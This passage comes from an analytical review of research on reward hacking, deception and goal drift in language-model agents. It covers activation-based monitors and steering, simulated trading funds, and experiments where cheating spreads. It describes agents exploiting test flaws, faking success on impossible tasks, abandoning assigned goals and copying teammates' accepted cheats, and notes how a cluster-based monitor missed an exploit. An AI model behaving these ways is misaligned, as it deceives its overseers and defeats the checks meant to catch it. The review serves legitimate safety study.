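| Impulse or craving | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | Not reported | 42.4% |
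| Fatigue | Not reported | 19.7% |

Agents that ate late also contradicted themselves more often, arguing both for waiting and for eating in 2.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% among those that ate early.

Reasons given early and late in a run may differ because different agents eat at different times, so the change doesn't establish that agents enter a different state late in a run. Agents playing "children" cited impulse in 53.8% of cases, while those playing "seniors" weighed costs and benefits in 63.8%. Models whose eating spiked early also tended to cite impulse. The stated reasons may not be the real causes either. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how people talk about self-control, and that an agent cannot plausibly cite fatigue before it has waited. Comparing early and late reasons within one model and one persona would remove the differences between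 agents, but each agent would still see in its prompt how long it had waited.

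## Switching models fitted to activations inside language models

Actions, outcomes and stated reasons are indirect evidence of an agent's hidden state. Researchers who have a model's weights can get more direct evidence by recording its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. A regime might appear in the activations before it affects any action, or without ever affecting one.

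Two groups have fitted switching models to the activations of language models that reason in text without tools. Three other groups have recorded activations during reward hacking or deception but analysed them with other methods.

### One vector per sentence

A language model processes text in tokens. At every token, each of its layers computes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers typically turn these vectors into a trajectory as follows.

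1. Split the model's written reasoning into sentences.
2. Record the vector at the last token of each sentence, in one chosen layer. By then the network has processed the whole sentence and everything before it.
3. Compress each vector to a few dozen numbers or fewer.

The result is a series of points, one for each sentence, so a "step" is a sentence, not an action. The compression is needed because a linear rule that predicts one vector of 4,000 numbers from another has 16 million coefficients, and a switching model has a separate rule for each regime. Compressing each vector to 40 numbers reduces this to 1,600 coefficients per rule.

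### Four regimes in eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded about 9,800 trajectories from eight models on seven benchmarks. They compressed the activation vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and kept 40 directions that held about half of the variance.

The researchers first fitted a single linear rule that predicts each vector from the one before. It explained 51% of the variance in the next vector (R² = 0.51). The rule's errors fell into several clusters, which the researchers took as a sign of separate regimes, and AIC and BIC suggested four. A switching model with four regimes, each with its own linear rule, reached an R² of 0.68 on new trajectories. In a second comparison, with both models restricted to the same 40 dimensions, R² was 0.58 with one regime and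 0.74 with four.

Four linear rules clearly predict better than one, but the data were poorly suited to testing for drift. To reduce noise, Carson and Reisizadeh removed every transition in which the vector moved less than a set distance. Gradual drift consists of small movements, so the filter probably removed much of the evidence for it. The trajectories were also too short to show how long a regime lasts, with about 40,000 transitions in total, or four per trajectory.

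Differences between the eight models may also explain some of the clusters. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems had an R² of 0.73 on that model and 0.48 on Mistral-7B solving similar problems. If models differ that much, a cluster of errors could correspond to one model rather than to one phase of reasoning.

Carson and Reisizadeh repeatedly suggest that some regimes may be "misaligned", but they do not establish this for the main data. They interpret the four regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down, composing an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a failure loop, but report no comparison with labelled sentences or wrong answers.

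### Planted misinformation

They did fit a regime for one kind of bad outcome in a separate experiment. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reasoned for about 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination, and in half of the conditions the researchers inserted prompts that promoted a false claim. After each sentence they asked the model whether the claim was true and computed a belief score:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

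Belief scores tended to stay near 0 or jump to near 1. The researchers fitted three regimes, which they call factual, transitional and misinformed. The inserted prompts greatly raised the chance of entering the misinformed regime. In that regime, the model's activations moved towards values associated with very high belief scores.

This is better evidence of a bad regime than anything in the main data, but the inserted prompts caused the switch. When the researchers simulated trajectories without the prompts' effect, the rapid shifts disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that misinformation in the context can change a model's answers quickly, but not that a model enters such a regime by itself.

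The belief score also exaggerates how sudden a change is, because it is a logistic function of the log-odds, log(P(True)/P(False)). If the log-odds rise steadily from −6 to 6 by 0.5 per sentence, the change takes 24 sentences, but the score is below 0.2 or above 0.8 for about 18 of them. A histogram of the scores would have two peaks even though the log-odds never jumped.

This experiment did compare the switching model with a nonlinear model that has no regimes, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU is a neural network that carries a continuous memory from step to step. For Llama-2-70B, the switching model had an R² of 0.72, while the GRU had 0.48 according to the paper's table and about 0.57 according to its text. However, a GRU is flexible enough to imitate a switching model quite closely, so its lower score may reflect how well the researchers trained it more than whether the activations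 really jump.

### Before and after training to reason

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version further trained in step-by-step reasoning. The models answered questions from three mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

To compress the vectors, they used a contrastive encoder called CEBRA, a neural network that learns which sentences belong together. For each sentence, the training procedure draws a positive example, which is a neighbouring sentence from the same solution. It also draws negative examples, which are distant sentences or sentences from other problems. The encoder learns to minimise

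−log [ e^(*s*₊/τ) / (e^(*s*₊/τ) + Σ e^(*s*₋/τ)) ]

where *s*₊ is the similarity between the sentence's compressed vector and the positive example's, each *s*₋ is its similarity to a negative example, and τ sets the scale. This quantity is small when neighbouring sentences end up close together and other sentences far away.

Harrasse and colleagues then fitted a Markov-switching model, with a linear rule for each regime, to the compressed vectors. They used a version of the Baum-Welch algorithm and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

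An encoder that learns to place neighbouring sentences close together could make regimes look persistent when they are not. The researchers therefore retrained it with positive examples drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences of the same solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average chance of staying in the same regime fell from 0.57 to 0.44 for the smallest base model, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 for its reasoning version. The reasoning version still had more persistent regimes than the base model in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

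The encoder's training therefore does not explain the difference between base and reasoning models, though it does seem to affect how persistent the regimes look in general. When the researchers used principal components instead, the regimes were much less persistent.

### What the stay probabilities add up to

The table below shows the main results, averaged over benchmarks. The effective number of regimes counts each rarely used regime as less than one. The distance from random switching measures how unequal the chances of moving to each regime are. The last column is calculated from the first two.

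| Model pair | Effective regimes, base → reasoning | Stay probability | Distance from random switching | Stay probability minus 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.6 → 5.3 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.0 → 5.8 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

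Despite the paper's title, the stay probability rose substantially only for Llama-8B, where the implied average stay went from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that persistence varies between models, and they consider the distance from random switching the most consistent sign that training reorganises the model's reasoning, because it rose in all four pairs.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation. If there are *K* regimes and no switch to another regime has a probability above 1/*K*, the distance equals the stay probability minus 1/*K*. The reported distances all match this formula to within 0.02, so they add almost no information to the other two columns. For Qwen-1.5B, for example, the distance rose because BIC selected about twice as many regimes, while the stay probability barely changed.

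The larger number of regimes is not strong evidence either, because BIC tends to add spurious regimes as data accumulate. Reasoning models usually write much longer solutions than base models, which gives more data to fit.

Fitting the wrong number of regimes also distorts the stay probability. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many regimes can split one regime into identical copies and fit the data equally well. Suppose a regime covers 30% of sentences and has a stay probability of 0.8. If the fitted model splits it into two copies, and each is equally likely to come next when the regime continues, the stay probability averaged over sentences falls by 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

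The comparison is fairer when both versions are given the same number of regimes. With five each, on GSM8K problems that both versions solved, the average stretch in one regime rose from 2.2 sentences to 4.7 for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B. Reasoning models do seem to stay in one region of activation space for more sentences, perhaps partly because they write more sentences at each stage of a solution.

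The researchers also trained Llama-8B on 100,000 reasoning examples and tracked its regimes during training. The effective number of regimes rose early in training, but the probability of staying in the same regime fell. They suggest that persistence may need longer or more thorough training.

### Controls that drift would also pass

Harrasse and colleagues checked the fitted regimes in several ways. One check was whether the sequence of regimes is a Markov chain. If *T* is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities, the probabilities of moving from one regime to another in two steps should be

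*T*⁽²⁾ = *T* × *T*

For reasoning models, the observed two-step probabilities came closer to satisfying the equation than those of randomly reordered sequences. This is weak support for the switching model, because a randomly reordered sequence also satisfies the equation, apart from chance error. Such a sequence is a Markov chain in which the present regime has no effect on the next.

A second check used BIC to compare first-order and second-order chains, and it favoured the first-order chain in most runs of the reasoning models. This is somewhat better evidence for regimes. If the regimes were only segments of a slow random walk, a walk that had just crossed a boundary would be likely to cross back, so the regime before the current one should help to predict the next. The test may have missed such an effect, though, because a second-order chain with six regimes has 150 more parameters,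 all of which BIC penalises, and because the algorithm that assigned the regimes assumed a first-order chain.

Next, they shuffled the sentences within each solution. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average stretch shrank from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The switching model's R² had been 0.061 higher than that of a single linear rule, but after shuffling it was 0.349 lower. Sentence order clearly matters, but it would matter just as much if the activations drifted, because shuffling also destroys slow movement.

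In the state-swap test, the researchers kept each regime's linear rule but applied the rules to the wrong regimes. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers, and the researchers conclude that the regimes are distinct. A smooth process with no regimes could give the same result. Suppose the next value is always the square of the present one, for values between −1 and 1. Two straight lines approximate this curve, −*x* for negative values and *x* for positive ones. Swapping the lines gives predictions with the wrong sign, even though a single rule covers the whole range.

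The researchers used a single linear rule as the baseline throughout. The alternatives they tried, which compressed the vectors or assigned regimes differently, were all switching models. They did not fit a nonlinear model without regimes, which is a serious gap because the dispute over monkey neurons centred on a model of that kind.

The gain over the linear rule was also modest. In the six pairs for which the paper tabulates it, the gain in R² ranged from 0.035 to 0.064 for reasoning models and from 0.062 to 0.116 for base models, and it was larger for the base model in every pair. If training to reason had created or sharpened the regimes, one would expect a larger gain for the reasoning models.

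### What the regimes correspond to

The regimes match stages of solving a problem. A separate language model labelled each sentence on GSM8K with a stage, such as planning, computing or checking. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Another regime contained most of the final answers.

This makes the regimes useful as a summary of the reasoning, but none of them is a regime of misbehaviour.

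### Transplants and pruning

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to change a base model's reasoning by steering it with the regimes of its reasoning version. Every 20 tokens, they worked out which regime the base model's activations were closest to, looked up the most likely next regime, and nudged the activations towards it. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of 50 such problems from GSM8K at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46% of 30.

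Some of that improvement would have happened without the nudges. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, but it still has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts. The baseline of zero comes from the attempts the researchers used to select the problems, and they report no new attempts without the nudges. A control with nudges in random directions would also have helped.

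Even if most of the improvement is real, it provides little evidence about switching. With stay probabilities around 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so the nudges mostly pushed the model to stay in its current regime.

The researchers then used the regimes to abandon bad attempts early. Their method, PrefixGuard, works as follows.

1. Start four attempts at a problem and stop each at a quarter of its token budget.
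2. Score each attempt. The score includes a penalty for time spent in regimes that were associated with wrong answers in earlier runs.
3. Continue the best attempt, add some new ones, and choose a final answer with a fixed scoring rule.

PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several attempts, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points and the largest was 12.5. Each combination had only 18 to 50 hard problems, and several gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The score combined the regime penalty with three other measures, and the paper does not separate their effects.

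These results concern wrong answers to questions, the closest this work comes to task failure. Harrasse and colleagues say they make no claim about tool use, long-horizon planning or agents.

### Clusters during reward hacking

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied actual misbehaviour. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming problems whose test software had three flaws. One let a program pass by exiting before the tests ran. The prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but reinforcement learning rewarded exploits that worked. Before this training, 5 of 1,995 responses contained an exploit. Afterwards, fixed rules flagged 970.

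Their encoder compresses the activations at every token into 128 numbers, which they call a macrostate. A small neural network predicts the next macrostate from the present one. This predictor is continuous and nonlinear, and it contains no regimes. The comparison of base and reasoning models did not include an alternative model of this kind.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu derived the regimes afterwards by dividing the macrostates into 64 clusters with the k-means algorithm and merging these into 12 groups. They fixed both numbers in advance. Another language model then named the clusters and groups from sample passages. The resulting maps are easy to read. In one response, the model works on the mathematics, considers how the tests will check its answer, and then writes an object that counts as equal to anything.

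K-means divides any data into as many clusters as the researcher requests. Suppose a trajectory moves along a line at constant speed for 60 steps, and we ask for six clusters. The algorithm returns six stretches of about ten steps each, so the probability of staying in the same cluster from one step to the next is about 0.9. These stretches look like persistent regimes, even though the trajectory moves the same way throughout.

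One cluster, which the researchers interpret as reasoning about the equality exploit, seems to have blurred edges. Its tokens had an average similarity of 0.80 to the cluster's own centre and 0.68 to the next nearest centre, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Text stayed in the cluster for an average of 5.6 tokens at a time, or a few words. The passages used to name the clusters left out tokens near the boundaries, so the names probably make the clusters sound more distinct than they are.

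The broader groups last longer, but their edges depended on how the researchers trained the encoder. They tried three versions on the same responses:

| Labels used to train the encoder | Groups in which most labelled tokens are hacking | Share of hacking tokens in these groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | One for reasoning about the tests, one for code of the equality exploit | 93.3% |
| Hacking or not | One broad group for reasoning about exploits and writing them | 98.5% |
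| Hacking and type of exploit | Separate groups for the equality exploit and for exiting early | 96.9% |

The first row is impressive because nearly all the hacking ended up in two of 12 groups, even though the encoder and the clustering used no labels. So the model's activations during hacking do differ from those during honest work. But the number of hacking regimes and what each contains changed with the labels, which should not happen if the boundaries are a fixed feature of the activations. In the version without labels, the code that exits early fell into a group for writing final answers, so a monitor that relied on the groups would have classed the model as not hacking at the moment it wrote the exploit.

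### The rise before the first hack

To find when the change happens, Ustaomeroglu and Qu aligned 278 responses at the first token labelled as hacking. At each token, they measured how much more similar the macrostate was to the nearest hacking cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The average difference began to rise before the first labelled token. It also rose in the 205 responses with at least 400 earlier tokens, so averaging different responses at different positions does not explain the rise.

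The rise in similarity is an average over responses, so sudden switches at different times could produce it as well as gradual drift. It may also give less early warning than it seems to, because the labels exclude passages in which the model considers an exploit without committing to it. In some responses, the model was therefore already openly discussing the exploit when the similarity rose.

An intervention suggests that the macrostate affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations towards a lower hacking score during generation, exploits fell from 24 of 64 responses to none, and all 12 honest solutions that had passed the tests still passed. They used an encoder trained with hacking labels and based the push on a continuous score rather than on the clusters. The result is good evidence that the score tracks a cause of hacking, but it doesn't show whether that cause has a few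 discrete values.

### A high score without an exploit

The hacking in that study took place within single responses. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, recorded a similar signal in agents that act over many steps. One environment was a text game of household tasks, to which they added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming the task was complete.

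They trained several versions of the same model by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The Control adapter learned from harmless examples, the Hack adapter from examples of reward hacking, and three others from mixtures with increasing shares of hacking. A classifier trained on activations from the Control and Hack versions then gave each token a reward-hack score between 0 and 1. These are the results for Qwen in the household game:

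| Adapter | Average reward-hack score | Share of actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.89 | 45.0% |
| Hack | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The Hack agent had the highest score but rarely cheated, while the Mix50 agent cheated in nearly half its actions. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score indicates a "latent policy state", and that the situation and the agent's uncertainty help determine whether the agent acts on it.

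They summarised the scores for each step with measures such as the average and the slope, then used logistic regression, not a hidden-state model, to predict whether the next action would be an exploit. The only discrete categories came from the adapters, which stay the same for a whole run. A score that is always high in the Hack agent is a lasting trait of that version of the model, whereas the regime hypothesis requires the agent to enter and leave a state during a run.

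The score predicted exploits fairly well. With all Qwen adapters combined, the chance that a step preceding an exploit scored higher than another step was 0.77. Some of this may come from differences between the adapters, since Mix50 produced most of the exploits. Within runs, the score was not a reliable warning. Wilhelm and Kao found no general rise before risky actions, and the patterns differed between versions of the model.

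### Deception before the deceptive step

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for deception earlier in an agent's run. (This is a different Li from the one who pressed models to change their answers.) Their agents, based on Qwen3-14B, had tasks they could not complete as asked, for instance because a file was missing or a tool was broken. Some agents reported the problem, while others invented a result or otherwise pretended to have succeeded.

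For each run, the researchers marked the decisive step, the first at which the agent's behaviour revealed the outcome, and used only activations from before it. They averaged these activations over tokens and steps to get one vector per layer for each run. They then trained a neural network to measure how close a run's vectors were to those of honest and deceptive runs. The training set had 1,500 runs and the test set had 500, and both sets were half honest and half deceptive.

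The detector ranked a deceptive run above an honest one 89.4% of the time when it used every step before the decisive one. It did just as well, at 90.4%, when it ignored the last seven of those steps. When it used only the first step of each run, the figure was 51.2%, no better than chance, and it rose to 80.0% with the first ten steps.

Li and colleagues describe deception as an evolving process whose signal gradually becomes easier to detect. Averaging over the steps so far would produce that pattern even if agents switched suddenly. If an agent changed completely at step 6, the new state would make up one sixth of the average after six steps, three eighths after eight and half after ten. Combining runs that switch at different steps would make the rise look even smoother.

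The two sets of figures may also describe different runs. A run with fewer than eight steps before the decisive one has nothing left once the last seven are removed, so the 90.4% figure can only come from longer runs. Most of these came from multi-stage tasks in which the agent had time to search and retry, and their outcomes may have been easier to predict.

It is also unclear how much of the signal was hidden. By the time an agent is about to deceive, its log may already show that it has stopped looking for the missing file or accepted a substitute. The study does not compare its detector with one that reads only the log, so the results show that deception can be predicted some steps ahead, but not that prediction requires activations.

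As with reward hacking, changing the activations changed the behaviour. The researchers pushed the activations of runs flagged by the detector towards those of honest runs. Of the flagged runs, 121 of the 216 that had been deceptive became honest, and 35 of the 48 that had been honest stayed honest. The method does not test for regimes, because it treats honesty and deception as two ends of a direction and takes the two classes from labels on whole runs.

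### Looking for gaps between states

Existing recordings could be used to test directly whether the model switches into hacking or drifts into it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu computed a similarity score at every token of the 278 hacking responses, then averaged the scores across responses. If the model switches, most tokens in a single response should have scores near one of two levels, with a quick crossing between them. If it drifts, many tokens should have intermediate scores, and the crossing should take up much of the response. The test should use the encoder trained without labels, since training on yes-or-no labels may push the scores towards two extremes.

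A second test could use the sentence vectors of Harrasse and colleagues to fit a nonlinear predictor without regimes, such as the small network that predicts macrostates, and compare it with the switching model on problems not used to fit either one. If the two predict equally well, the regimes are a convenient way to describe a continuous process. If the switching model predicts better, and does not show the same advantage on data simulated from the nonlinear predictor, that would be the first good evidence from these recordings that the language model's internal states are discrete.

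## Experiments on goal drift and on cheating that spreads or persists

The best case for a continuous account comes from conversations in which researchers measured a model's behaviour at every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that models moved a limited distance from their goal and then stayed about that far away, and that reminders brought them closer again. They measured how much a model's text differed from a stronger model's, and did not measure failure or misbehaviour.

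### Divergence that levels off

At each turn, Dongre and colleagues gave the same conversation to a test model and to GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. If the test model gives the next token *y* the probability *q*(*y*) and the reference gives it *p*(*y*), the divergence is

*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

*D* is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the test model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5, *D* is 0.37.

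In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for less and less formal changes over eight turns. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. The average divergence did not keep growing in either task. Dongre and colleagues describe it with the recurrence

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

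where *g* is the systematic tendency to move up or down from the present level, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is negative at high levels and positive at low ones, *D* settles near an equilibrium *D*\*. This is a mean-reverting process with a term added for reminders. They also give a bound,

|*D*ₜ − *D*\*| ≤ λᵗ |*D*₀ − *D*\*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

where ε is the largest possible noise, δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders, and λ, which they assume lies between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that survives each turn.

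To estimate the equilibrium, they regressed the change in divergence on its level:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* *D*ₜ + noise, which gives *D*\* = −*a*/*b*

They take a negative slope *b* as evidence of a restoring force. All six of their slopes were negative.

| Model | Reminders | Slope *b* | Estimated equilibrium | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
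| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

### Independent noise gives the same slope

Suppose that the divergence at every turn is a fixed mean *m* plus independent noise with variance *v*. Nothing carries over between turns, so there is no drift for any force to reverse. But a turn that happens to be high will usually come before a lower one. The change to the next turn includes the present turn's noise with a minus sign, so its covariance with the present level is −*v*, and

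*b* = −*v* / *v* = −1

The intercept is *m*, so −*a*/*b* is also *m*. The "equilibrium" is just the average of the data.

For a process with a stable average and variance, the slope is *b* = *r* − 1, where *r* is the correlation between neighbouring turns. The slope is therefore negative for any such process, including one that switches between regimes. The earlier example agent has *r* = 0.75, so its slope is −0.25.

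The six estimates have a median of −1.15, and independent noise over eight turns would give about −1.14. The noise value is slightly below −1 because the mean is estimated from the same few values. The fit is also no better than noise would give. *Recovery after stroke* gives a formula for the correlation between a starting value and its later change. For independent values of equal variance, the correlation is −0.71, so R² would be 0.5. The average R² in the table is 0.53.

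Medical researchers have met this problem before. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best for patients who started with the highest readings. The pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

Two further details weaken the case for a restoring force. The bound requires λ = 1 + *b* to lie between 0 and 1, but five of the six slopes are below −1. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, 1 + *b* is −1.44, so under the fitted equation a deviation of 1 from 17.6 becomes −1.44, then 2.1, and keeps growing. The fits also seem to use only seven points each, since eight turns contain seven changes and every rank correlation in the paper is a value that exactly seven points can produce. With so few points, even a random walk would give a slope of roughly −0.6 on average, so these slopes can hardly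 rule out accumulating drift.

The flat averages are better evidence against steady growth, at least over about eight turns. But much of the divergence may come from differences in how LLaMA and GPT-4.1 write, which would exist without any drift.

The reminders are the most convincing part of the study because the researchers controlled them. In the customer task, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%, and another language model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The effect was less consistent in the rewriting task, where LLaMA-3.1-70B's estimated equilibrium rose. Reminders can evidently change behaviour, but they would also do so if the model had switched regimes and the reminder switched it back.

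### Changes that appear early and stay level

A process that levels off should show some growth first, but two studies with longer histories found little growth. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, of which 90% were the same. The effect on later judgments did not grow with the number of verdicts. *AMEL* considers this consistent with an equilibrium, but an effect that was complete within five turns would produce the same result.

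Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured tone rather than misbehaviour in 57 real working sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, they copied the context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and scored whether the answer kept to the model's usual manner. They compared these scores with those after an equal length of meaningless filler.

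The change in manner was present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work changed the models' manner about as much, so the change did not depend on a particular sequence of events. In tests on one long session, a single exchange of about 78 tokens returned nearly all the models to their usual manner.

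This pattern looks like a quick response to the kind of text in the context, and it does not fit a quantity that accumulates step by step. The size of the effect is uncertain. The five language models that judged the answers disagreed even about the direction of the average change across the 57 sessions.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied one kind of misbehaviour, departing from an assigned goal. Each agent managed an investment fund, with instructions to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in it. For 30 trading quarters, news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders pushed the agent towards the other goal.

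The drift score compared the share of the budget an agent invested in line with its goal against the share in a run without pressure. It ranged from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). Under a plain prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Prompting them to ignore everything except their goal lowered the scores considerably.

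These scores do not show whether the change was gradual, because they count all investments since the start of the run. An agent that invests correctly for 15 quarters and then puts everything into the wrong stocks scores 0.06 at quarter 16, 0.25 at quarter 20 and 0.5 at quarter 30.

In a harder version, agents temporarily pursued the opposite goal and then had to return to their own. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measurable drift in its investments in any of its 240 runs, some of which had temporary phases of 64 quarters.

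To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. They concluded that agents mainly copy the pattern of earlier replies in their context, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant. If they are right, a Markov-switching model suits these agents better than a plain HMM, because earlier actions affect later ones directly.

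### Taking over from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Under the same kind of pressure, all of the models kept to their goal for 30 quarters with only small fluctuations. The researchers then had each model manage the fund for ten more quarters, starting from the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted.

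Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually increased it. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting generally recognised the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a second environment, where they decided the order of patients in an emergency-room queue.

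Inherited drift can look like a continuation, because the trajectory keeps going the same way after a new model takes over. But the new model had not drifted before, so the record changed its behaviour abruptly. Neither description requires a hidden regime, because the cause is text that anyone can read.

Menon and colleagues replaced the cumulative score with one based on the fund's current holdings, which allows for recovery. The new score can still make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose an agent inherits 100 units of the wrong stocks, buys 10 units of the right ones each quarter and never sells. Its score is 0.91 after one quarter and 0.5 after ten, though its purchases were correct from the start. Most models behaved similarly in one version of the experiment, putting new money into the right stocks but keeping the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the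 instructions required agents to use the whole budget. Each quarter's purchases would be better evidence than the holdings of whether an agent changed suddenly or gradually.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a switch. Agents pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the agents' original instructions to require low emissions. Over the next ten quarters, agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one.

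The environment forces the agent to choose between the goals, so a gradual internal change can abruptly switch its choice by crossing a threshold. Two distinct outcomes therefore do not establish that there are two distinct internal states. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes how this could happen when a model learns from examples in its context. Evidence for a pattern grows smoothly with the number of examples *N*, in proportion to *N*^(1−α). The probability that the model follows the pattern is a logistic function of that evidence, so its behaviour can change quickly after many examples with little visible effect.

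An experiment could test whether inherited drift is gradual or a switch by giving the new agent 5, 10, 20 or 30 quarters of the weaker agent's record. If longer records made each run's purchases a little worse, that would suggest gradual change. If they only raised the share of runs that went completely wrong, that would suggest a switch, or at least a sharp threshold.

### Twelve steps averaged over ten runs

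Coding agents also break instructions more often as pressure builds. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming requests in random order. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule was to put efficiency above security, the share of runs in which GPT-5 mini broke it rose from zero to 100% by step 9.

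GPT-5 mini broke the rule by adding a security check that the rule told it to leave out, so the agents were not becoming careless in the usual sense. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency, GPT-5 mini drifted little.

Each choice was either a violation or not, and the curve averages ten runs, so it could come from ten agents that drifted gradually or ten that switched abruptly at different steps. The order of the choices within each run would help distinguish the two. An agent that switches once and never returns changes its choice exactly once. If an agent's chance of a violation instead rises evenly from zero at step 1 to certainty at step 9, and each choice is otherwise independent, it changes its choice 2.75 times on average. Over ten runs, that would mean about 27 changes instead of 10. Saebo and colleagues have released their logs, so anyone could count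 the changes.

In the same setting, one of ten runs of Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule at every step and the other nine never did. The average is a steady 10%, which doesn't describe any of the runs. The run that broke the rule did so from the first step, so neither drift nor a switch during the run explains the difference.

### After one accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming task with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs or tamper with the tests, but allowed them to stop and report the problem. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted each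 one.

In teams whose record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Both figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. Other conditions with the same model show how much depended on what the agent could read:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence explaining that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests | 44% |
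| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| The same cheat, presented as a teammate's | 100% |

The fifth row shows that an agent that finds a successful cheat in its own history will usually cheat, even if it didn't write that cheat itself. This is evidence that memory explains the repeated cheating that Roth and colleagues found in Wordle.

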